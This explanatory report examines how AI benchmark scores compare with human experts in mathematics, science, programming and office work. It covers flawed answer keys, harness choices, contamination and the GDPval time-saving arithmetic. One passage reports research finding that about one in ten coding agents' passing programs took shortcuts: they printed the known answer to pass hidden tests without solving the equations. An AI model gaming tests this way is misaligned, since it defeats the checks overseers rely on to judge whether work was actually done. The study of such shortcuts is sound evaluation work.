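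Phan and colleagues write that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, though not an ability to do research independently. Each question needs expert knowledge, but we can't infer from this what score an expert would get. The questions come from specialists in different fields, and no person has sat the whole exam as a baseline. A specialist in hummingbird anatomy would probably fail nearly all of it, so a model that scores 10% might already beat any individual. All the contributors together, each answering their own questions, would score close to 100% by the exam's answer key. No score between those extremes marks the point at which a model passes "the experts".

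The answer key is also in dispute. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that applies AI to biology, estimated that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's organisers partly reproduced the finding and began a regularly revised version. If 30% of the chemistry answers were wrong, a chemist who answered every question correctly would score only about 70%, and a model that scored much higher would have to be giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

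Accounts of the September 2026 scores differ on which model achieved which, but the columns of the original table in OpenAI's announcement of Astra are clear. With tools such as web search, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, Claude Fable 5 63.8% and Claude Opus 5 63.6%, while Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, scored 57.2%. The table has no scores for Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Later that month the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest listed score on it, 80.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon with 71.3%. The increase from 65% to 80% does not measure progress, because both the model and the selection of questions changed.

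### Leaked questions and unrepresentative people

A model that has seen a test question during training may remember the answer instead of working it out, a problem researchers call contamination. A model with web search may also find the answer online during the test, and most of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam have been public since January 2025. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect models that do well only on the public ones.

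Another defence is to write new questions. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that models might have read about these flaws, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. Some of the drop may have another cause, because OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may not permit the attack the test requires, so even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%. New questions remove the suspicion that a model memorised the answers, but they cannot show how much memory contributed to the old score unless the two sets are equally hard.

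Errors in the human score are harder to notice, because developers test people once and then reuse the result for years. Suppose ten accountants take a test and their scores typically differ from their average by 15 points. The choice of accountants alone gives that average a standard error of 15/√10, or nearly five points, however many questions the test has. Recruiting more people reduces this error, but it does not correct for people who had no reason to try. A panel paid the same for a guess as for an hour's thought may produce a precise average that is far too low.

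### ARC-AGI-3 and the claim of AGI

The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Answer format can matter too. Epoch AI gives credit on GPQA Diamond only for answers in a set format, and some models have scored below random guessing as a result. The most prominent dispute over a harness concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation.

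ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill. They received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 per completed game, so they had a reason to persist. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

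"Human level" can still mean several things here. ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person solves them all. The median includes only people who completed a level. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

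OpenAI published that analysis in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI found that the foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records, a method called "compaction", instead of deleting the oldest moves. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

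When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. The Standard harness offers every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. Both sets of results come from games that the foundation does not publish. Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

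| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, even the lowest setting beat the best result on the Standard harness by 34 points, and every run cost less than the cheapest Standard one. OpenAI's announcement gave 99.9%, the best of the six adapter scores, and mentioned the change of settings in a footnote. The next column of its table showed 7.8% for Sol, a result from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how this mismatched comparison spread through the press, including TNW's own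 coverage. The fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both models and gives 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement in one generation. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia, so perfect play is not unique to Astra.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes that a future general intelligence should succeed with it. The adapter is a better guide to what someone could achieve with Astra, because any developer can switch on the same features. It is arguably also closer to the human test, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. The higher figure therefore seems more relevant to judging what a malicious user could do with a model, and the lower one to judging how much Astra had improved on its predecessors.

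The release also came with a claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He told reporters, "I think it might be about this model," and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." The headline of TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) attributes the claim to him without his hedging. TNW later wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score, but none of the remarks Axios quotes mention ARC-AGI-3.

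ARC Prize declined to make the claim. When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did meet the efficiency part of that definition within these games. With the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to remain less efficient than people, and it called the result a material milestone. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize wrote that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The result cannot show how well Astra would handle an accounting client whose goals are unclear and change during the year.

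OpenAI altered five metrics in its launch announcement after release, according to a *Fortune* finding reported by TNW. On one internal test, the share of answers in which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call it "benchmaxxing" when a company repeats tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave a more ordinary explanation, saying that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch while settings and grading are still changing. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a figure, which would help outsiders tell corrections from the selection of favourable results.

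### Standards for human baselines

A reader can check for many of these problems if the developer reports how it tested people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, but its requirements for human baselines would suit almost any subject. Under the standard, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their scores, the resources available to them and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

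OpenAI's 2024 announcement reports little of this for GPQA Diamond. It gives the experts' qualifications but not their number, score or working conditions. ARC Prize does much better, reporting the approximate number of people, their pay, how it calculated the baseline, and that they had no scratch pad or code interpreter. Humanity's Last Exam has no human score, so the equivalent would be an explanation of why.

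*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole STREAM standard, which covers more than human baselines. All three reports included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report, so none fully met the standard. The reports predated the standard, and three are too few to describe the whole industry. Some gaps should be easy to close, because developers could adopt practices their competitors already follow.

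## Mathematics, science and programming

Models and people are easy to compare in mathematics and programming because the checks that supply rewards in training also make answers easy to mark. Within about two years, these comparisons have moved from school contests to previously unanswered questions.

### Contests

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's answers. The choice of grader matters because contestants write full proofs, and a proof with a gap earns only some of the points. By autumn 2026, models were earning full marks in international contests, according to *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, an article in the Czech business daily e15. In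 2023, ChatGPT had earned barely a fifth of the points in a high-school olympiad.

Physics contests show similar progress. A system called Physics Supernova scored 23.5 of 30 points on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, placing 14th among 406 contestants (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems*).

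Programming contests need no expert graders, since a program runs each submission against hidden test cases. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. But the organisers had already solved these problems and expected good students to solve them within hours, as with all contest problems.

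### Known answers and open problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 has no time limit, but its problems still have known answers. Mathematicians wrote the research-level problems so that a program can check each definite answer. When the benchmark appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI, and it later solved the last problem that no model had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

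The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the revised Tier 4 contains 43 problems. The corrections probably account for little of the rise, because the revised set is still hard for weaker models. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% on it, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 36.6%.

Physicists tried to rule out memorised answers by collecting problems that had never appeared online. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) describes the collection, TheoPhysEval, which Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bangalore started. Its 50 problems are small unpublished research results, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day. Astra had web access and other tools, and the team initially gave it a score of almost 90%. To find out where Astra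 had gone wrong, they gave it the human answers, and it identified subtle errors in several of them. After rechecking, the team marked 49 of Astra's 50 answers correct. Each correct answer cost less than $3 on average.

Rechecking only the answers on which the model and the key disagree can raise a score but not lower it, because nobody looks for cases where both are wrong. Still, the errors were real, and Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, acknowledged writing one of the faulty answers. Raju does not plan a harder set, because the contributors already supplied the hardest problems they could.

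Astra did far worse on problems without a known answer. Epoch AI gave it 68 open problems from the list that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. It solved 2 (about 3%) within a fixed budget and reportedly 5 (about 7%) across all attempts.

Whoever writes a FrontierMath problem has already solved it, so existing methods are known to be enough. A model also only has to produce the right number, which it can sometimes do with faulty reasoning. With an open problem, nobody knows whether the statement is true or whether a proof needs mathematics that doesn't exist yet. A solution is a whole proof, which someone has to check. Open problems are also the ones left after people have solved the easier ones, so a very capable model could still score low on them.

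Some new results come from known methods. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, the science writer and former physicist von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to solve a problem from his old field. He chose a calculation that physicists knew how to do in principle but that seemed to require too much computation. About a month later, Claude had computed the quantity, a nine-loop amplitude in a simplified theory of particle physics. Von Hippel preferred this test to a mathematical conjecture because no one can tell how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it.

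### New theorems and who has checked them

The largest claims about open problems rely on Lean, a programming language for proofs. The author writes every definition and step as code, and a checking program accepts the proof only if each step follows logically. Readers therefore don't need to trust the author's reasoning, but they do need to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem as mathematicians understand it. If the code defined a "smooth" flow too loosely, for instance, a valid proof could establish a much easier theorem.

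On 8 September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million award. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution stops being smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can do so in finite time. OpenAI released a Lean proof with the paper. About 10,000 cooperating agents took less than four days, according to e15. That is up to 40,000 agent-days, or about 110 years of work for a single agent, so a comparison with one mathematician is a poor measure of efficiency.

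Mathematicians immediately disputed who deserved the credit. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating before the announcement and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, notes that the mathematicians on the other side of the dispute had published their own Lean proofs. The dispute also affects the strength of the evidence, because a model that builds on someone else's key idea has shown less ability than one that finds the idea itself.

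Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two do not match. Hansen believes the code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore looks secure, but the computer did not check the proof given in the paper.

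Hansen's study appeared on 6 October, the day OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. According to e15, the French Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found that the model had solved 16 problems on which he had worked for years. The Association for Human Mathematics called the mass release a "demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Even if every manuscript is correct, the model's success rate cannot be calculated without the number of problems it attempted. Epoch AI's Erdős test is smaller and used a different model, but it is useful because it includes that number.

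OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. Two were a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both, so experts could begin to examine them. The third was a 1,147-page proof concerning another Millennium Prize Problem, which is to establish a rigorous foundation for Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind most of particle physics. OpenAI withheld this proof while five outside physicists reviewed it.

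The physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, after checking whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponds to the official problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They published the code but not the written proof, which they said "we do not claim to fully understand". The result covers only the first half of the problem, the existence of the theory, and not the second half, the "mass gap". Edward Witten, who helped formulate the official problem, called the proof a very important milestone. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, the model contributed a great deal of skilled labour to a programme whose direction was already known. Witten sees no comparable starting point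 for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checkers the next day. On the day of the release, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Mathematicians are still reading a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

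These results show much more about mathematical ability than any exam score could. But Alpöge's proof shows what an expert working with a model can do, and it is unclear how much of the proof a less expert user could have got from Claude.

### Programming and faulty tests

A Lean check of whether a proof answers a question can be wrong only if someone has stated the question badly. Software tests can more easily give wrong results. For example, a program may be required to report an error when a date is missing, while the hidden test accepts only one wording of the message. A program that solves the problem but words the message differently would fail the test.

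OpenAI found many such cases in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems. In February 2026 it published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up roughly 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly, without guessing what the tests required, might score only about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower a score and remembered answers raise it, and the score alone does not show which effect is larger. A score above 84% would be suspicious, since a model that passes a faulty test may have remembered the expected solution. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It also found faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

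Newer tests are designed to resemble a programmer's work more closely. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), experts write the requests, which have a median length of 148 words. The median reference solution changes 471 lines of code, so the agent has to study an unfamiliar program to work out most of what the request implies. The benchmark keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private and stores the reference solutions where the agent can't read them.

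On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, OpenAI lists 57.9% for Astra and 37.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% when Anthropic released it later that month, according to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5*. OpenAI's table has no human score for this test. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports that an early tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, and that an engineering team would have needed weeks. Anthropic sells the model and chose this customer's success story, so it probably shows better than its typical performance.

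A program can also pass hidden tests without doing the task. *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (2026) examined programs that agents wrote to solve equations from physics and engineering. People who set such tasks often choose the solution first and derive the equation from it, so they know the right answer. For example, they might pick u = sin(x), calculate that −u″ = sin(x), and ask for a program that finds u from that equation. An agent that spots the pattern can write a program that prints sin(x) without solving the equation. About one in ten of the programs that passed did something like this.

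The agents could usually do the work without the shortcut. When the researchers ruled it out, the agents solved the equations, and the programs that the researchers tested on changed data remained correct. The researchers also found errors in the benchmark itself, including a wrong sign in ten tasks. They propose reading the accepted programs and rerunning them on altered versions of the problem, which takes more effort than counting passes but would catch both kinds of error.

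### Better programs than the experts'

EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (1 December 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks. Each run started with a working program, which the agent had up to 12 hours to edit or replace. The agent could measure its progress on development data, but separate, hidden test cases determined the final score. It won a task only if its program scored higher than the expert solution. GPT-6.1 Sol won 81 tasks, GLM-5.3 won 67 and Grok 4.7 won 61.

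Claude won 72 tasks by more than five points, which is most of its wins. Its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is much less certain, because each system had only one run per task and, if we treat the tasks as a sample, the standard error of the difference is about five points, as large as the difference itself. The comparison with human experts is also limited, because each expert solution is a finished program that its author might also improve if given 12 more hours, the same development data and a score to beat.

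The size of an improvement matters as much as the number of wins. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested four older agents on improving published methods in 20 scientific benchmarks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised scores by 10.4% on average, but most of that came from three benchmarks, where it gained 64.4%, 46.4% and 14.7%. Its average gain on the other 17 was about 5%.

The tasks in *FrontierCS 2* (2026) require more than tuning. Its designers deleted the code behind the main contribution of each of 48 computer science papers, and agents had to write a replacement. In most tasks, the benchmark grades the replacement against the original. According to *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026), Opus 5.5 passed 28 tasks, with five hours for each and no internet access. The agents had an advantage over the original researchers, who first had to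 find out that the problem was worth solving and that a better method existed.

STEMBench, a benchmark by Avanesyan and colleagues, gives the best indication of which scientific tasks favour the models. It has twelve problems from particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience, each scored with the measure that researchers in that field already use to compare methods. Each problem has two reference scores, one from a program that uses no knowledge of the field and one from a reproduction of a published method. On one search for new particles, these scores are 0.327 and 0.912, so knowledge of the field accounts for almost two thirds of the expert score.

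On seven of the twelve problems, at least one of eight leading models beat the expert reference. This compares the best of eight models with one published method per problem, so different models may have won different problems. No model won the other five, which required the models to estimate their own uncertainty, infer hidden causes, or classify patients from hospitals whose data they had not seen.

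The last of these uses brain scans to identify people with autism. Scanners differ between hospitals, and a program can learn to recognise the scanner instead of the condition. It will then look accurate on the data the agent can see but fail at a new hospital. Estimates of uncertainty can mislead in a similar way, because a narrow range looks more precise than a wide one but scores worse if it misses the true value too often. An agent with 12 hours can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that raise its score on development data. This works well when that score predicts the final result, as it presumably did for most of the 86 wins. When it doesn't, more attempts may only raise the development score without improving the final result.

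### Where scores remain low

In OpenAI's own results, its best model often fails problems on several science tests. One of these, GeneBench Pro, consists of genetics problems with attached data files. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports that, at the benchmark's launch, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the problems at its highest reasoning level and 31.5% in Pro mode. GPT-5 had scored below 5% on an earlier version. In September, OpenAI gave scores of 37.1% for Astra and 32.3% for Sol. Scores have risen steeply since GPT-5, but Astra's 4.8-point lead over Sol is not much larger than the 3.6-point range of Sol's published scores.

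On LifeSciBench, a set of 750 life sciences tasks graded using experts' rubrics, Astra scored 60.3% and Sol 59.9%. Astra's large gains over Sol in mathematics did not carry over to these tasks.

Terminal-Bench-Science tests models on 70 workflows from researchers' own work in five areas of science. In Terminal-Bench's own results, Claude Opus 5 ranks first with 30.0%, ahead of Sol with 22.4%. The tasks were calibrated against these two models, the strongest at the time, so the low scores are partly due to how the tasks were selected, as with Humanity's Last Exam. Astra later did better than Opus 5.5 on the benchmark, according to Business Today.

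*ScienceIDE* (2026) tests the ability to repair and extend scientific programs of 10,000 to 100,000 lines. With one hour per task, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 67.1% of the 85 hardest tasks and Astra 63.1%. *Unsatz* (2026) tests scientific discovery in 80 invented worlds, where the agent isn't told what mathematical form the answer will take. Astra solved 48 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and no other agent solved more than 24. When the researchers repeated the test on some worlds, the two leaders had the same outcome only 78% of the time.

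The contrast is sharpest within the work of a single model:

| Test | What Astra has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | Calculate a definite answer to a stated physics problem | 98% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Calculate a definite answer to a stated mathematics problem | 97.6% |
| ScienceIDE-Hard | Repair or extend a large scientific program within an hour | 63.1% |
| LifeSciBench | Complete life-science tasks to an expert's rubric | 60.3% |
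| Unsatz | Discover a rule without knowing its form | 60% |
| GeneBench Pro | Analyse genetic data | 37.1% |

The scores are on different scales, and the tests differ in time limits and tools, but Astra did best where someone had already turned the science into a precise question. A geneticist analysing a dataset has to decide which samples to exclude, which statistical model fits and whether an odd result is a discovery or a labelling error. One bad decision can make the answer wrong without causing a visible failure, and a long project makes one more likely because it involves more decisions.

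CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, is hard for a different reason. Each answer must be a formula, a number or a working Python function, which is much harder to guess than one of four multiple-choice options. In its current index, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* counts only a hard subset of 40 of the 70 problems in the second version, which lowers the scores. TheoPhysEval shows that research-level physics is not in itself beyond the models.

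Scientists have had the same difficulty with AI agents' judgement. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* summarises eight case studies by OpenAI and academic partners, mostly in biology. The agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, so much of the researchers' effort moved from writing code to checking it. In one study, agents combined 15 quality-control tools into a single program that cut a run from more than 15 hours to less than 15 minutes. In another, they rewrote a widely used program that matches fragments of genetic code to their place in the genome. On 10,000 short fragments from yeast, the new version agreed with the old one 99.8% of the time, but a biologist still has to decide whether the remaining 0.2% matters.

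## Law, finance and office work

Only a qualified reader can tell whether a legal memo is sound, whereas a program can check a proof or run code. Comparisons in law, finance and office work are therefore slow and expensive, and their results depend partly on what the readers value. The largest such comparison is GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks.

### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, the researchers took about five occupations that people do mostly on a computer, choosing those with the highest total wages. People in the 44 occupations, who include lawyers, accountants, financial managers, nurses and concierges, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

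At the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues presented 1,320 tasks written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and modelled on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with files attached, and the professional's own finished version. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a formatted guide to booking the club's accommodation, using one attached document that lists the steps and another that contains the screenshots.

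OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the paper's scores come from this subset. The professionals estimated that half of the 220 take five hours or less and that the longest takes 100 hours. Each model attempted each task three times, and three judges from the relevant occupation compared each attempt with the professional's version without being told which was which. This gave 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking more than an hour on average. Judges could sometimes guess the source because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok, a model from xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name.

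In GDPval, two judges agreed 71% of the time. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each judge independently finds it with probability q. Two judges then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.71 when q is about 0.82. Under these assumptions, a model whose work was better every time would win only about 82% of its comparisons. Real judges can also declare a tie, and they may disagree because they value different things, so this ceiling is not exact. But GDPval may not be able to measure much further improvement once a model scores above 80%.

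OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time. It costs much less than an hour of a lawyer's time, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for the experts.

### Scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

The win-or-tie rate has risen quickly:

| Model | Win-or-tie rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | September 2025 |
| o3 | 35.2% | September 2025 |
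| GPT-5 | 39.0% | September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | September 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | April 2026 |

In the first version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models had matched or beaten the experts in "just over half the tasks", which contradicts their own figure of 47.6% for the best model. They changed this to "just under half" in a later version. Their update for the ICLR conference gives the top model a score of roughly 74%, in line with GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

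OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* describes that model as the company's first to perform at or above the level of a human expert. Judges clearly preferred GPT-5.2's work in 49.8% of comparisons, called 21.1% a tie and preferred the professional's work in 29.1%. The same announcement gives GPT-5 35.5% clear wins and 3.3% ties. The combined share of wins and ties rose by 32 points between the two models, and more than half of that rise came from ties. Ties may have become more common because the models' work got closer in quality to the professionals', or because judges grew readier to declare them, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. The choice of measure therefore matters. Epoch AI charts clear wins by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative, while OpenAI's announcements lead with wins plus ties.

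OpenAI said the GPT-5.2 result came from expert human judges. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 84.9% but does not identify the judges. It also lists 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the leading developers' models were further apart on office work than on GPQA Diamond, where the same models were within a point of each other.

These April figures appear to be the latest that compare models with professionals on GDPval. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) replaced the win-or-tie rate with GDPval-AA v2, which rates models with Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748, Claude Fable 5 1,760 and GPT-5.5 1,494. By the usual Elo formula, Sol should win about 81% of its encounters with GPT-5.5, but the rating does not show how often either would beat a professional. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra in September contain no GDPval result.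 According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company made another comparison between models in November, reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer projects.

OpenAI created the benchmark, sells several of the models it ranks and decides which results to announce. To its credit, it published a result in which a competitor's model came first. Its commercial interest in professional work has since become more direct. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services*, published a week after Astra's launch, markets a version of ChatGPT that uses Astra for financial research, modelling and client documents.

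### What the judges reward

Judges wrote down why they preferred one piece of work over another, and a model sorted their reasons into categories. The most common complaint was that the model being judged had not followed the instructions. GPT-5, for example, omitted required content in 5.4% of its attempts, while judges cited factual errors in 2.2%. The true rate of factual errors may be higher, because judges could report only the errors they noticed.

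Appearance also seems to matter a great deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) highlights a chart of win rates by file format. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the time on plain-text tasks, 46% on PDFs and 48% on slides. The Decoder suspects that neat layout, which plain text lacks, impresses judges even when the content is no better. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks also differ in occupation and type, which could explain some of the gap.

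An experiment with GPT-5 gives The Decoder's explanation some support. More than half of the PDFs the model produced contained stray black squares. The researchers prompted it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, and they made a few changes to the harness, including choosing the best of four attempts. The squares disappeared and the win rate rose by about five percentage points, although the model's knowledge of law and accounting had not changed. This is a real improvement, since a client would also object to black squares, but it means that some of the gap between models and professionals in 2025 was due to presentation, which is easier to fix than poor judgement.

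Raising the reasoning effort from low to high added up to 4.3 points for o3 and 6.1 points for GPT-5. These gains are modest compared with o1's on contest mathematics when it used more computation. A possible reason is that a model drafting a memo has no test it can run to check its work.

Long tasks and incomplete requests are common in real offices, and the paper found that win rates were lower for both. Win rates were highest for tasks that take a professional up to two hours and fell steadily as the tasks got longer. They also fell when the researchers shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the attached files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 struggled to work out the missing context, much as the models in the button-pressing game were worse at gathering evidence than at using it.

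The full requests therefore make GDPval easier than ordinary work. OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark does not cover tasks that require a model to build up context or improve its work over several drafts. It also leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data or talking to other people. For example, an accountant who notices that a client's travel expenses have doubled would normally phone the client, but GDPval does not test this step.

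### How much time a model saves

GPT-5 completed the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals. This comparison ignores the time someone needs to read the result and the chance that it is unusable. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also estimated the time for a professional who tries the model once, reviews its work and redoes the task from scratch if the work is not good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

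Here M is the model's working time, R the time for the review, w the chance that the model's work is good enough, and H the time a professional needs to do the task alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 39%, which leaves a 61% chance of having to redo the work:

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional saves about 44 minutes on a 404-minute job, so the 90-fold advantage shrinks to 1.12-fold (404/360).

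Using the model saves time only if T is less than H, which requires

w > (M + R)/H

For GPT-5, the break-even success rate is 113.5/404, or about 28%. Trying a model that succeeds less often than this would take a professional longer, on average, than working without it. GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, would have lengthened a 404-minute job to about 464 minutes. OpenAI's o4-mini, at 29.1%, would have saved almost no time. In this calculation, a model's value depends much more on its success rate than on its speed, because the time it spends writing is negligible compared with the time people spend reading and redoing its work.

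Patwardhan and colleagues define w as how often judges rate the model's work better than the professional's. But their 39.0% for GPT-5 is close to the 38.8% that OpenAI later gave for wins and ties together, which suggests that it includes ties. Counting only clear wins (35.5%) would reduce the saving to 1.08-fold. Counting ties seems more sensible, because someone who wants to save time has no reason to redo work that is as good as their own. Even 39% may be too low, since a memo can be worse than an expert's and still be good enough to send.

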